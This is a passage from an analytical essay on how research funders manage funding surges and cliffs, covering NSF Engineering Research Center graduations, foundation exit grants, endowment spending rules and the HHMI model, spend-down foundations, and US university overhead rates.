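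The surviving centers' budgets did less well. The median was about $2 million a year, and the range was $0.3 million to $50 million. A few very large budgets raised the mean to about $6 million. The 21 centers that NSF was funding in 2009 averaged $7.6 million from all sources, about 41% of it from NSF. An average center that lost only NSF's share would still have had about $4.5 million. The survivors' median of $2 million suggests that they lost other funding too, though the two groups worked in different fields and a median isn't directly comparable to a mean.

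The end of NSF funding plausibly gives other funders a reason to leave. Companies had joined partly because each dollar they paid gave them access to research that NSF was also paying for. Some also asked why NSF was abandoning a center if its research was so good, since a planned ending can look like a negative evaluation to people who don't know the end date was set in advance.

Graduated centers that kept their income replaced NSF funding with a mix of industry, state, university and other federal money. University support during the transition ranged from $50,000 to $1 million a year. The ERC Association's history describes the arrangements at 12 of the early centers, and Williams and Lewis list which of them were still running in 2010.

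| University or state money at graduation | Centers | Disbanded by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Some promised | 4 | 0 |
| None | 8 | 4 |

All four closures were among the eight unsupported centers, but this is weak evidence, because it would happen about one time in seven even if money made no difference. Universities may also have backed the centers that looked likeliest to last. The Minnesota center, one of the four with promised support, was reported closed in a 2005 survey but appeared as active in 2010. The Maryland center did best of the four. The state legislature gave it a permanent $600,000 a year, the provost added $200,000 a year for about four years, and its total support had reached $25 million by 2005. The University of Colorado gave its center nothing and later kept the royalties from the center's inventions, and the center disbanded.

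The centers cut whatever NSF's flexible money had paid for and other funders would not support. Two-thirds had planned to drop their programs for schoolchildren and visiting undergraduates, and 60% abolished the post of education director. Most took on more short-term, applied work for companies. Two-thirds of the surviving centers reported that teamwork and collaboration between departments had suffered. Faculty also spent more time looking for grants.

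The results look better if one leaves out the centers that closed, as Williams and Lewis show by reporting some figures both ways.

| Reported change after graduation | All responding centers | Surviving centers only |
|---|---|---|
| Less funding | over 80% | over 70% |
| Fewer faculty | 62% | 47% |
| Fewer graduate students | 57% | 40% |
| Fewer undergraduates | 70% | 57% |

Even the first column probably overstates the program's success. Seven of the 33 directors did not respond, and Williams and Lewis say they have little information on the less successful centers. An earlier NSF survey in 2005 got usable answers from only half of the graduated centers. The figures also leave out the centers that NSF had already cut after a bad review, eight of the 64 it funded between 1985 and 2014. The Swiss figures have the same weakness, and so does a study of nine other NSF-funded centers, which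 train technicians. ATE Central's *Epilogue Project Finds ATE Centers’ Ideas Persist* reports that these centers' work lasted where they had built a network of partners early, but the nine were chosen for their legacy, so the study can't show how often partners fail to help.

Planning early seems to matter, though the evidence is mostly directors' impressions. More than a third of the centers waited until the last two or three years to think about self-sufficiency. In *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies*, the ERC Association now advises starting to plan by year 3 and having a business plan by year 5. The choice of strategy also seems to matter. Eight of the ten centers that did best had planned to remain much the same kind of center, compared with three of the eight that struggled most. However, the struggling centers may have changed direction because they were already short of money.

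### When a foundation leaves

A foundation can leave a field without a legislative vote, so its grantees may get little warning. The same three questions apply: how much notice does it give, how large is its final grant, and do other donors replace it?

When Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, left US criminal justice reform, it committed $50 million over three and a half years to Just Impact, a new independent organization started by the program's staff. It had funded the area since the mid-2010s and announced the change in November 2021. It said it expected its money to do more good elsewhere, particularly in global health.

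The exit grant gave notice that the program was ending and tapered its funding. The researcher Nuño Sempere, who criticized the program in 2022, put its total cost at about $200 million, including the exit grant. That leaves about $150 million for the earlier years, or a little over $20 million a year if most of it went out between 2015 and 2021. The exit grant paid about $14 million a year, roughly two-thirds of that average.

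Whether a final grant is large enough depends on how quickly other donors can replace it. Suppose a charity gets $1 million a year from a departing foundation and can raise another $250,000 of yearly income with each year of effort. It needs four years to fill the gap. If the foundation pays $750,000, $500,000 and $250,000 in the first three years, the charity's budget never falls, and the exit costs the foundation one and a half times its usual yearly grant. In general, if replacement takes n years at an even pace, the final grant has to be

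usual yearly grant × (n − 1) ÷ 2

By this formula, Open Philanthropy's $50 million would be enough if other donors took between five and six years to replace its funding and Just Impact spread the money over the whole period. If Just Impact spent the money in three and a half years, other donors would have to replace the funding faster.

Replacement donors might not arrive at all. Open Philanthropy handed its decisions to people at Just Impact who knew the field, so grantees did not have to start again with strangers, but Just Impact still had to find new funding once the grant ran out. Open Philanthropy's stated reason for leaving could have made that harder, much as NSF's exit puzzled companies, because a donor who shares its goals might also conclude that the money should go elsewhere. It is hard to tell from outside how much other donors have added, because charities report their income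 each year but rarely say which new gifts replaced old ones.

An exit grant gives less protection when the departing funder provides most of the field's money. If a foundation provides a tenth of a charity's income, other donors can replace it with small increases. If it provides 80% of the income of every group in the field, the remaining donors would have to give five times as much to replace it. The formula still applies, but n could be decades.

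### Extensions, lost work and early departures

End dates become less credible when funders extend them. A director judging only by the 1993 competition would have estimated a three-in-four chance of another award and could sensibly have kept hiring. After later failures, the overall success rate fell to three in ten. NSF gained credibility by refusing good centers, and each exception would have weakened it. The EU's 2024–2026 grant, EBRAINS 2.0, is also partly an extension, and participants in the next large European program will probably notice.

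A rigid end date can stop work that is still worth funding. Williams and Lewis report that most graduated centers considered the ten- or eleven-year limit arbitrary. Some centers mature early and then decline, while others are still doing frontier research when they reach the limit. Three-quarters of the directors thought NSF was too optimistic about centers becoming self-sufficient. Yet 60% said ten years was long enough to establish a center and change how a university does research, and objected mainly to how suddenly the money stopped.

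A review before the end date solves part of this problem. The funder can decide at the start to extend only, say, the best quarter of its projects, and to judge them against new proposals. The review has to come early enough for groups that don't get an extension to shrink in an orderly way. For the ten-year program in the example, that means year 6, which is also when NSF held its second renewal review. If the funder waits until year 9, every grantee will spend nearly the whole program hoping for an extension, and most will have admitted students they can't support.

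NSF also considered paying graduated centers a smaller amount indefinitely. A study it commissioned in 2000 suggested continued support for the basic research and shared equipment that centers were losing, or a separate pool of money for the most successful centers. NSF refused because its staff wanted to invest in new fields and had seen old centers fail to move into them, and because board policy allowed only one ten-year award without a new competition.

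Cost helps explain the refusal. Paying $1 million a year to each of the 27 survivors of 2010 would cost NSF $27 million a year, enough for four and a half new centers at today's peak rate of $6 million each. The bill would grow with every group that graduated. A permanent core is easier to afford if it covers a few resources the whole field uses, such as a data archive or a test facility, and leaves individual laboratories to compete for funding.

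Staff may also leave before a program ends. Researchers with the best prospects elsewhere can go first, so the program may lose more talent than money in its last years. In the survey, 57% of the centers had trouble keeping faculty committed during the transition, and many faculty lost interest once the large blocks of funding shrank. Those who stayed tended to value the center's equipment or collaborations for their own work.

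The end date is meant to prompt some early departures, because a researcher who finds a new post in year 9 isn't looking for one in year 11. But the funder still has to keep the people it needs to finish the work, and it could promise them a payment for staying to the last day. At a center with 20 staff who earn $100,000 each, an extra three months' salary would cost $500,000, or about a fifth of NSF's final-year payment under the 2024 terms. The center would have to set that money aside in a better-funded year, and because grant money can't be carried past the end date, it would need to pay the bonus just before then.

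## Endowments and the HHMI model

An endowment is meant to fund research indefinitely, unlike a program with a sunset clause, which is designed to end. A donor gives an institution one large sum, and the institution invests it and spends a small part of its value each year. At a 4% payout, $1 billion supports about $40 million of research a year.

That $40 million keeps its buying power as long as the investments earn 4% a year after inflation. If research costs rise by 2.7% a year, the investments need to return about 6.7%, plus management fees. A small shortfall erodes the fund slowly. A fund that earns 3% after inflation and pays out 4% shrinks by 1% a year and takes about 70 years to halve.

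An endowment appeals to a research field because a large gift no longer causes a surge. If the donor handed out the $1 billion over five years, laboratories would hire on the basis of $200 million a year and then lose all of it. With an endowment, they can plan their hiring around $40 million a year from the start, and students can expect roughly the same number of posts to exist when they finish. In exchange, the field depends on financial markets instead of a legislature.

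### Spending rules in a falling market

The spending rule, the formula that sets how much the institution may spend each year, determines how quickly a market fall reaches the laboratories. The simplest rule spends a flat share of the fund's current value, so a 30% fall in the market cuts research by 30% at once. Smoothing rules spread the cut over several years. One of them gives most of the weight to last year's spending:

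this year's spending = 80% × last year's spending, adjusted for inflation + 20% × (4% × current value)

Other rules tie spending to the fund's average value over time. In 2010 the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, had a rule that capped yearly spending at 5% of its portfolio's average value over the previous 12 quarters.

Suppose a market crash cuts a $1,000 million endowment to $700 million, and the fund then goes back to earning 4% a year after inflation. The table shows yearly spending in millions of inflation-adjusted dollars.

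| Year | 4% of current value | 4% of three-year average value | 80/20 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 28.0 | 31.9 | 35.6 |
| 3 | 28.0 | 27.7 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 31.4 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 28.0 |
| Long run | 28.0 | 27.5 | 25.7 |

Under the 80/20 rule, spending falls by 6% in the first year, a fifth of the market's fall. If each post costs $1 million a year and 5% of researchers leave annually, the program can make nearly all of the early cuts by not replacing those who leave. Hardly anyone would lose a job, but the program would hire almost nobody for three years. Smoothing therefore protects current researchers much better than it protects students about to finish their training.

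This protection leaves later spending permanently about 8% lower than under the flat rule, because for nine years the 80/20 rule draws more money from a fund that has already shrunk. Smoothing relies on markets recovering and works best when they recover quickly. If the market had regained its loss within a year, spending under the 80/20 rule would have dipped to $37.6 million and then started climbing again, while spending under the flat rule would have fallen to $28 million and then risen back to about $40 million.

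The rule also slows spending growth when the market rises. After a 30% gain, spending grows by 6% instead of 30%, so a boom in share prices does not cause a hiring surge.

### How a gift of aircraft shares became an endowment

The best-known endowed research funder in the United States is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). Howard Hughes, the aviator and businessman, chartered it in December 1953 with himself as the only trustee and gave it all the shares of the Hughes Aircraft Company. According to the encyclopedia entry *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, the transaction left the institute with $18 million of debt and no endowment. In its first decade, it had to pass most of the money it received from Hughes Aircraft to another of Hughes's companies.

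HHMI was still running only a $3 million research program in 1975. Hughes died in 1976, and in 1985 the aircraft company sold for $5 billion. Soon afterward HHMI was spending about $200 million a year and expected to reach $300 million by 1990, according to *Donald Fredrickson*, an interview in The Scientist with HHMI's president at the time. So a new endowment can itself create a funding surge. Fredrickson expected growth to level off soon because HHMI now knew how large its endowment was, though few surges have such a predictable limit.

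HHMI also had a long dispute with the Internal Revenue Service over its tax status because it did not want to be subject to the rules for private foundations. The Tax Policy Center's *Congress Has Increased the Tax on College and University Endowments* (2025) explains that a 1969 law requires most such foundations to distribute at least 5% of their assets every year, because otherwise they could accumulate wealth without spending any of it on charity. HHMI argued that it was a medical research organization, a category for institutions that do research themselves.

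The two sides settled in 1987. HHMI agreed to spend $500 million more over the next ten years, or $50 million a year on top of the $200 million it was already spending annually, as Greene reported in *HHMI to Boost, Broaden Spending on Research*. That raised its annual spending to about 5% of the proceeds from selling the aircraft company. The agreement also let HHMI make education grants and give fellowships to independent researchers for the first time.

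As a medical research organization, HHMI must spend at least 3.5% of its endowment each year on research it conducts itself and on related overhead. Grants and investment fees do not count. This tax category helps explain why HHMI hires scientists, whereas most funders give them grants. It also lowers the amount HHMI must spend, since 3.5% of its current assets is about $970 million a year, while the 5% required of private foundations would be about $1,380 million. If a new private foundation's investments earn 4% after inflation, the 5% rule shrinks its endowment by about 1% a year, which makes it harder for the foundation to last forever.

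HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) show net assets of $27.6 billion at the end of August 2025 and expenses of $1.05 billion for the year, or 3.8% of net assets. Investments returned $3.1 billion, about three times what HHMI spent. Net assets grew by 8%, and expenses fell slightly.

### Seven-year terms and a two-year exit

HHMI's main program employs established scientists, called Investigators, who work in their own university laboratories. They receive full salary and benefits for seven-year terms, which HHMI can renew any number of times after a scientific review. Support comes to about $11 million per Investigator per term, according to Montanari (2024) in *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program*. The figure was roughly $9 million for an earlier group, whose appointment Tenn reported in *New HHMI Investigator Cohort Announced*.

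HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options* sets out a two-year phase-out for laboratories that fail their review, starting when the current term ends. The scientist keeps the same salary scale and laboratory budget for both years, and HHMI keeps paying the university for the space. NSF's Engineering Research Centers, by comparison, lose about a third of their funding in each of their last two years. The HHMI version gives the laboratory more time to find other money but leaves a bigger drop at the end.

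Two more rules soften that drop. An Investigator with at least $100,000 left in the laboratory budget can ask HHMI to give the unspent money, up to $500,000, to the university for continued research. An Investigator who finds other support early can leave at least nine months before the end and have HHMI turn the remaining budget and base salary into a gift of up to $1.5 million. Without this option, a scientist with a new grant would have a reason to stay on HHMI's payroll until the last day. The university may not take overhead from either gift.

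Investigators who have passed at least two reviews can request a longer phase-out, of up to five years, instead of another review. Their budget stays the same during the phase-out, but they receive no gift at the end. They must apply at least a year before the review and cannot withdraw the request. A scientist who served three full terms and then took the full phase-out would have had 26 years of support. The policy gives senior scientists a dignified way to leave and lets HHMI know years ahead which places will open.

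These terms commit HHMI to heavy spending years ahead. If Investigators' terms end at evenly spaced dates, about a seventh come up for renewal each year, and a decision not to renew one saves nothing for two years. HHMI therefore cannot cut its main program quickly, which is good for the laboratories as long as its investments can cover the cost. According to HHMI's accounts, these long commitments are why it has to balance growth against steady returns and ready cash.

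HHMI rents laboratory space from the universities, so it does not end up owning buildings it no longer needs. Its payments at a site end when it no longer supports anyone there, which leaves the universities with the risk of empty space.

HHMI Investigator positions have become available less often. In 2024 HHMI was holding its Investigator competition every three years. UC Davis Health, which advises its faculty on applying, now lists it as a five-yearly competition, with the next round open from September 28, 2027 to March 7, 2028. The total number of positions need not change. If HHMI has 300 Investigators and loses 5% of them a year, it can appoint 45 every three years or 75 every five. But although the endowment steadies the funding, a scientist who narrowly misses a round now waits five years for another chance, and whole groups of appointments come up for review together.

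### What the comparison with other scientists tests

The most cited evidence for the HHMI model is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009). It compares life scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of other prestigious early-career awards, such as Pew, Searle and Packard scholarships. The comparison group relied on NIH grants, which are shorter than HHMI appointments and pay for a defined project.

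HHMI picks scientists who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would overstate the program's effect. To correct for this, the economists gave more weight to the comparison scientists whose earlier careers looked most like those of the HHMI group. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, rather than its level. This removes any fixed difference in talent between the groups.

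In its preferred estimates, "Incentives and Creativity" (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) finds that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and the number of those papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also moved toward newer lines of research. The paper interprets these results as support for the theory that people explore more in creative work when they have a long horizon and can survive early failure. HHMI's terms meet those conditions because the first review comes late and the phase-out gives scientists who fail it time to recover.

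Weighting cannot correct for promise that HHMI's panels may have seen but that did not yet show up in publication records. Scientists whose work was about to improve would have pulled ahead without HHMI's support. HHMI also gave its scientists more money, freedom and prestige, so the 96% figure cannot be attributed to the long funding term alone. Prestige could raise citations without any change in the research.

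The larger problem for the question of boom and bust is that the study tests whether long terms and tolerance of failure lead to better science, not whether an endowment shields laboratories from funding cycles. HHMI appointed the investigators in the study shortly before the NIH doubling, so both groups worked during years of generous funding. A test of protection would compare how many HHMI and NIH laboratories had to shrink after 2003.

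A funder can also copy the long terms without an endowment. A government agency that paid for seven-year appointments in full at the start would let a scientist plan about as far ahead. Nor does an endowment guarantee long terms, since it could pay for one-year projects.

### What endowed funders did after 2008

The financial crisis is a more direct test of smoothing. HHMI's fiscal years end in August, so most of the crash falls in fiscal year 2009. HHMI's *Finance & Investments* gives the following figures for the endowment and disbursements (the money it paid out).

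| Fiscal year | Endowment | Disbursements | Disbursements as a share of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $14.7 billion | $717 million | 4.9% |
| 2006 | $16.3 billion | $781 million | 4.8% |
| 2007 | $18.7 billion | $726 million | 3.9% |
| 2008 | $17.5 billion | $764 million | 4.4% |
| 2009 | $14.0 billion | $831 million | 5.9% |

HHMI's endowment lost 20% of its value in a year, but the institute spent 9% more. Had it spent the same share of its endowment as in 2008, its spending would have fallen to about $610 million. By 2011 its disbursements had reached $905 million, according to HHMI's *Finance & Investments* (2011), although the endowment was still well below its 2007 level.

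HHMI kept spending largely by choice. The legal minimum, 3.5% of the endowment's value, fell 20% along with the endowment, and HHMI was spending far above it. To make this easier, HHMI issued $600 million of bonds in August 2009 to set up a reserve for its research program, enough for almost nine months of spending. A funder with cash from bonds does not have to sell shares at the bottom of the market.

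There were some cuts within the total. Robert Tjian, who had just become HHMI's president, wrote in *From the President* that it had "reduced spending in all areas," though he may have meant compared with earlier plans, since the amount paid out rose. HHMI's promised but unpaid grants also fell from $202 million to $132 million during the year, so it was paying off old grants faster than it was making new ones. HHMI's scientists were safe, and the squeeze probably fell on people hoping for a new grant, as it did at NIH after 2003.

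Other endowed funders did worse. The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a foundation that supports biomedical scientists, suspended most of its grant programs in fiscal year 2010 and reduced payments to many people who already held awards, according to its *2010 report* (2010). It restored both the following year, when its investments had recovered. Young scientists who were ready to apply during the suspension faced a slump that an endowment was supposed to prevent. The National Academy of Sciences held its spending to 4% in 2010, although its rule allowed 5%.

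Universities had the same trouble on a larger scale. Their endowments lost 18.7% of their value in fiscal year 2009, according to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Harvard's fell 29.5%, from $36.9 billion to $26.0 billion, according to Harvard Magazine's *$11 Billion Less* (2009), but its payout rose that year. The next year, Harvard received 7% less from its endowment for operations. Under the 80/20 rule, a 30% fall leads to almost the same first-year cut, 6%.

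Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, found that universities often don't follow their own smoothing rules. After losses, universities pay out less than their stated policy allows, but after gains they don't pay out more. The economists call this "endowment hoarding." The effect is strongest where the endowment is close to its value when the university's president took office, which suggests that presidents dislike leaving behind a smaller fund than they inherited. Scientists are therefore likely to get less than a smoothing rule provides for in bad years, when the rule is supposed to help.

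NBER's *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010) summarizes a finding from an earlier version of the study, *Why I Lost My Secretary* (2010). Universities with more money in hedge funds, private equity and other investments that are hard to sell made larger cuts to faculty and secretaries in downturns. A university that cannot sell part of its portfolio has to find the money elsewhere, often when donations and state support are also falling.

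In August 2025, HHMI also had $16.9 billion in investments like these that it could not have redeemed within a year. It still had access to $11.5 billion, about eleven years of spending at the current rate. Most universities rely on their endowments for a smaller part of their budgets than HHMI does and have many other claims on the money, so Brown and colleagues' results may not carry over to a fund with a single purpose. But the Burroughs Wellcome cuts suggest that a single purpose is not enough to protect a fund's spending.

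### Other ways to endow research

Australia's parliament created the Medical Research Future Fund, an endowment held within government, in 2015. The government built up its capital to A$20 billion by 2020, so yearly payments could start small and grow with the fund before levelling off. In 2021 parliament fixed the yearly ceiling at A$650 million from 2022–23, or 3.25% of the target capital. A fixed sum protects researchers from market swings, but with costs rising by 2.7% a year it loses nearly a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years. Parliament can also change the rule or spend the capital on something else.

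The United States uses federal grants to build endowments at minority-serving institutions for research on minority health and health disparities. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) limits one type of grant to institutions whose endowment is no more than half the national median for similar institutions. The institution must invest the money within 90 days and may not spend the original sum, the corpus, until 20 years after the project period ends. Until then, it may spend only the fund's value above the corpus, and nothing in the first year.

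This rule protects the capital but makes spending less steady. Suppose an institution receives $10 million and spends all the gains as they come, and then the fund falls 30% to $7 million. At a return of 6.7% a year, the fund needs six years to get back above $10 million, and the institution can spend nothing until then. The flat-share rule would have cut its spending by only 30%. The institution can protect itself by leaving some of the gains in the fund during good years, but then its spending starts more slowly. The corpus is fixed in dollars, so at 2.7% inflation it loses about 41% of its real value over 20 years.

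An endowed institute employs its own researchers in its own buildings. HHMI runs one, the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, alongside its support for university scientists. Rockefeller University in New York, another endowed center of biomedical research, reported $2.8 billion of investments in June 2025 (Rockefeller University, 2025), which would support about $111 million a year at a 4% payout. An institute with permanent staff has trouble adjusting when the market falls. During the financial crisis, Rockefeller University's *Financial Crisis Update* to staff forecast a 25% loss of endowment returns in 2009, followed by a flat year and then growth of 8% or 9%. Even with that recovery, the university's finance department projected a deficit of $15 million in 2011 and as much as $30 million in later years, because costs would stay at the old level.

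### Spending everything by a set date

A donor who doesn't need the fund to last forever can choose a spend-down, in which a foundation spends all its capital by a set date. It can then pay out much more each year. If the fund earns a real return r and has to last n years, the level yearly payment is

fund × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The table applies this to $1 billion earning 4% after inflation.

| Length of the fund | Yearly spending |
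|---|---|
| 5 years | $225 million |
| 10 years | $123 million |
| 20 years | $74 million |
| 30 years | $58 million |
| 50 years | $47 million |
| Forever | $40 million |

A fund with a closing date can pay out more each year than a permanent one, but the advantage shrinks quickly as the date gets later. A 50-year fund pays only about 16% more a year, so a donor gives up little by making it permanent. The main choice is between a permanent fund and one that lasts roughly 10 or 20 years.

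The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust, which funded biomedical research, gave away about $500 million in 15 years and closed in the late 1990s. The Gates Foundation announced in 2025 that it would spend more than $200 billion and close by the end of 2045.

A spend-down brings back the funding cliff that an endowment removes, so it needs a taper and a handover like any other program with an end date. Splitting the gift between the two still leaves a cliff unless the donor tapers the spending. If the donor spends half of the $1 billion over ten years and endows the other half, the field gets $82 million a year for a decade and then $20 million a year, a drop of 76%. The donor would have to taper the ten-year half so that total spending falls gradually to $20 million.

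### What a permanent fund costs

An endowment pays out only a small share of its value each year, so $1 billion supports only about 25 HHMI Investigators at a time, at about $11 million each over seven years. HHMI is one of the largest science philanthropies in the world, but it spends roughly 2% of what NIH does, so a 2% cut to NIH would take about as much money out of biomedicine as closing HHMI. An endowment can keep its own scientists working through a slump, but it cannot prevent the slump for everyone else unless it is enormous compared with the field.

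The endowment also spends more slowly, taking 31 years to pay out the $1,233 million that the ten-year spend-down in the table pays out in total. If the research is only useful within the next ten years, the endowment provides $400 million for it, less than a third as much. The endowment still has its $1 billion at that point and can fund other work, unless the donor restricted it to one subject. Donors often do, and a fund restricted to a question that someone has already answered is a poor use of money.

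Entrenchment is harder to measure. Montanari counted 22 HHMI Investigators at Stanford and 21 at Berkeley, and seven more institutions had at least ten. Cory Miller, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Diego, complained to her that the vast majority of Investigators had trained with someone whom HHMI already supported. He offered no count, and strong laboratories would attract strong students in any system. But a funder that can renew the same people indefinitely is in a poor position to notice what it has missed.

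HHMI seems to have taken the criticism seriously. In December 2024 its chief scientific officer told Investigators that the next competition would be open only to universities with no more than one Investigator, according to a Princeton scientist who was told of the plan. A spokesperson confirmed a "new focus" for a round then due in late 2025 but gave no details. The eligibility rules HHMI now advertises concern career stage, requiring at least seven years in an independent faculty post, with no upper limit.

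The independence that makes an endowment steady also weakens its accountability, because nobody outside has to approve its budget. HHMI's early history is an extreme case, in which the sole trustee sent most of the institute's income back to his own company. The modern institute has a full board and publishes audited accounts, but its spending raises a milder concern. Between 2011 and 2025, its net assets grew by about 75%, while its yearly spending grew by about 16%, well below the rise in research costs. The two spending totals use different accounting, so the comparison is rough, but the fund appears to have grown faster than the research spending it supports. A legislature that let its research budget lose value while its savings grew that much would face complaints.

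The usual answer is a payout floor of 3.5% or 5%, which forces out some money but does not address quality or choice of topic. A donor could require an outside review every ten years, with the power to raise the payout or change the research topic, though this power would make the funding less predictable. No spending rule removes the risk of concentrated wealth. HHMI's money was in a single company until 1985, and a donor whose fortune is in AI companies would have the same problem until the fund sold its shares.

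## Limits on overhead and on salaries paid from grants

Overhead, also called indirect costs or facilities and administrative (F&A) costs, is what a funder pays on top of a project's direct costs to cover buildings and administration. In the United States, the rules on overhead influence how many buildings universities put up and how many scientists they hire. Some critics want to limit overhead because they think the present rules encourage universities to expand during a boom and count on future grants to pay for the expansion. Others mainly want to save money, and the limits they favor would do less to soften slumps.

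### How a university's rate is built

Each US university negotiates an overhead rate with the federal government and applies it to its federal grants. The formula is

overhead rate = (facilities pool + administration pool) ÷ base of direct costs

The facilities pool contains research's share of depreciation on buildings and equipment, interest on building loans, utilities, maintenance and libraries. The administration pool contains research's share of accounting, personnel, department offices and similar costs. The base contains most direct research costs, such as salaries, supplies and travel, but leaves out large equipment, tuition and much of the money a university passes on to partner institutions.

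Since 1991, federal rules have limited the administration part of a university's overhead rate to 26%. Suppose a university's research has a base of $400 million a year, all from federal grants, with a facilities pool of $116 million (29% of the base) and an administration pool of $120 million (30%). The limit reduces the university's rate from 59% to 55%, and it has to cover the remaining $16 million of administration itself.

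The table shows one of its grants for a year, at 55% and at 15%.

| | 55% rate | 15% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, supplies and travel (in the base) | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Equipment and tuition (outside the base) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Overhead | $220,000 | $60,000 |
| Total grant | $720,000 | $560,000 |

At the 55% rate, overhead takes up 31% of the grant, because the rate is a percentage of direct costs, not of the total. Press reports often confuse the two. Roll Call's *Senators spurn budget request for NIH overhead cost cap* (2026) puts overhead at major institutions at 30% to 70% of the total grant, but these are percentages of direct costs, and a 70% rate takes up at most 41% of a grant. According to Zhang's *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (2026), some universities have rates of 60% or more, and any university may use a minimum rate of 15%.

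If the example university had to use a 15% overhead rate for everything, it would collect $60 million a year instead of $220 million. The $60 million would cover about a quarter of the $236 million it spends on the two pools.

### Why overhead can enlarge a surge

An overhead rate reflects a university's average overhead costs, and one more grant usually adds less than the average because facilities such as the library and the payroll system are already in place. If a new laboratory moves into half-empty space and raises overhead costs by 30 cents per dollar of base, a 55% rate leaves 25 cents toward the university's other overhead costs. Expansion therefore looks attractive as long as the university has spare capacity.

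Universities gain even more when grants pay professors' salaries. Alberts and colleagues point out that those salaries also earn overhead. If a professor's salary and benefits cost $200,000, the university can pay that from its own funds, or it can have grants pay her, spend nothing, and receive $110,000 in overhead. Alberts and colleagues blame this incentive for the huge growth in soft money (salaries that depend on grants) while the number of professors with institutional support stagnated.

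Buildings work similarly, because a university can include the cost of borrowing for them in its overhead calculation. In his 2013 essay *The writing on the wall*, the pharmacologist Henry Bourne argued that the two rules together encourage construction, and that until they change, universities would be "crazy not to invest scarce funds in buildings rather than people." A university that pays a professor's salary itself gets less overhead than if a grant had paid, but it can recover part of what it spends on a laboratory.

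During a surge, the example university adds laboratories that cost $29 million a year to own and run, and wins grants that add $100 million to its base. This brings its facilities pool to $145 million and its base to $500 million. The rate is still 29%, and grants are paying for the new laboratories in full.

Then a slump takes away $75 million of the new grants. The laboratories still cost as much, but a 29% facilities rate on a base of $425 million brings in only $123 million, leaving the university about $22 million short each year. Rates usually last several years, but at the next negotiation the facilities part rises to 34% and the whole rate to 60%. The grant in the table now costs the agency $740,000 instead of $720,000. A flat budget therefore pays for fewer grants just when more laboratories are competing for them.

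Soft money also increases that competition, because scientists who depend on grants for their own pay will keep applying at odds that would make others stop. In the two-proposal model described earlier, a scientist stops writing a second proposal when her chance of success falls below about 11% if an award is worth ten times the cost of applying. If the award also pays her salary and is therefore worth twenty times that cost, she stops at about 5%.

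Universities had good reason to expect NIH's budget to keep growing. Bourne calculates that it grew by about 9% a year on average between 1970 and 1998, even before the doubling. A university that took out a 30-year loan in 1985 on that assumption would have been right, but one that borrowed in 2002 had only one more year of strong growth ahead.

### The universities' reply

Universities answer that they already lose money on federal research, so they can hardly be expanding for profit. The example university does lose $16 million a year because of the limit on administration. With a 15% overhead rate, it would receive $560,000 for a grant that costs it $736,000, or 76% of the full cost.

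British universities work under partial reimbursement of this sort. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, has generally paid 80% of the full cost of the research it supports since 2002, according to RAND's *Modelling changes to UKRI's Full Economic Costing policy* (2026). Universities UK's *Recovery of full economic costs* (2026) warns that cost recovery is getting worse and advises universities to check how they price, choose and run their projects. The system has lasted more than twenty years, but it relies on universities having other income to cover the rest.

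The two sides can both be right, because a university may lose money on its research as a whole and still gain by moving one more professor's salary onto a grant instead of paying it itself. The universities have a stronger case against a general cut in the overhead rate than against changes to the particular payments that reward expansion. Alberts and colleagues accept one real advantage of the present system, which is that universities receive overhead only for projects that reviewers have judged worth funding.

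### Which limits change the incentive to expand

"Capping overhead" can mean several policies. The table shows how much grants would pay the university under different rules for the professor who costs $200,000 a year, assuming that interest and depreciation on buildings make up 16 points of the 55% rate.

| Rule | Salary from grants | Overhead on the salary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | $200,000 | $110,000 | $310,000 |
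| Administration limit lowered from 26% to 20% | $200,000 | $98,000 | $298,000 |
| Funder pays half of building interest and depreciation | $200,000 | $94,000 | $294,000 |
| Flat cap of 15% | $200,000 | $30,000 | $230,000 |
| No overhead on professors' salaries | $200,000 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Grants pay at most half the salary | $100,000 | $55,000 | $155,000 |

A flat cap changes the incentive, but its effect depends heavily on when the funder imposes it. If a funder announces a 15% cap before a surge, universities will build much less, because a laboratory whose space costs 29% of its base could not pay for itself. If the funder imposes the cap after the surge, universities still have to repay their loans, and the cap mostly takes away the money for doing so. A flat cap also leaves the professor's whole salary on the grant, and it doesn't necessarily save money. If an agency kept its budget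 and spent the savings on more grants like the one in the table, it could make 29% more of them, which could set off a new surge in hiring at universities that could no longer afford the space.

A limit on the administration pool alone mostly reduces what the government pays. A university whose administrative costs exceed the 26% limit gets 26 cents for administration on each extra dollar of base, however much it spends, so it has a reason to keep those costs down. The limit does not weaken its incentive to build laboratories or pay salaries from grants. The government adopted the limit in 1991 after auditors questioned Stanford University's overhead charges, which included depreciation on a yacht. It was in force throughout the NIH doubling and the accompanying building boom, so it evidently did not stop universities from expanding.

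A limit on how fast overhead may grow could apply to the rate or to the total amount. In the example, freezing the rate would make no difference during the surge, because grants and buildings grew together and the rate stayed at 55%. In the slump, the freeze would stop the rate from rising to 60% and leave the university to pay for its empty space. A university that expected this might build less. A limit on the total would take effect earlier, during the surge. Overhead payments in the example rise from $220 million to $275 million, and if that takes three years, a limit of 3% a year would allow only $240 million. The university would have to find $35 million a year from other sources to run its larger operation, so it would probably choose a smaller one.

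A limit on overhead growth favors universities that are already large. A young university that wins more grants on merit would lose overhead on them, while an old one with a shrinking program would lose nothing. Neither Alberts and colleagues nor Bourne reports testing whether a growth limit softens a slump, so the case for one rests on arithmetic.

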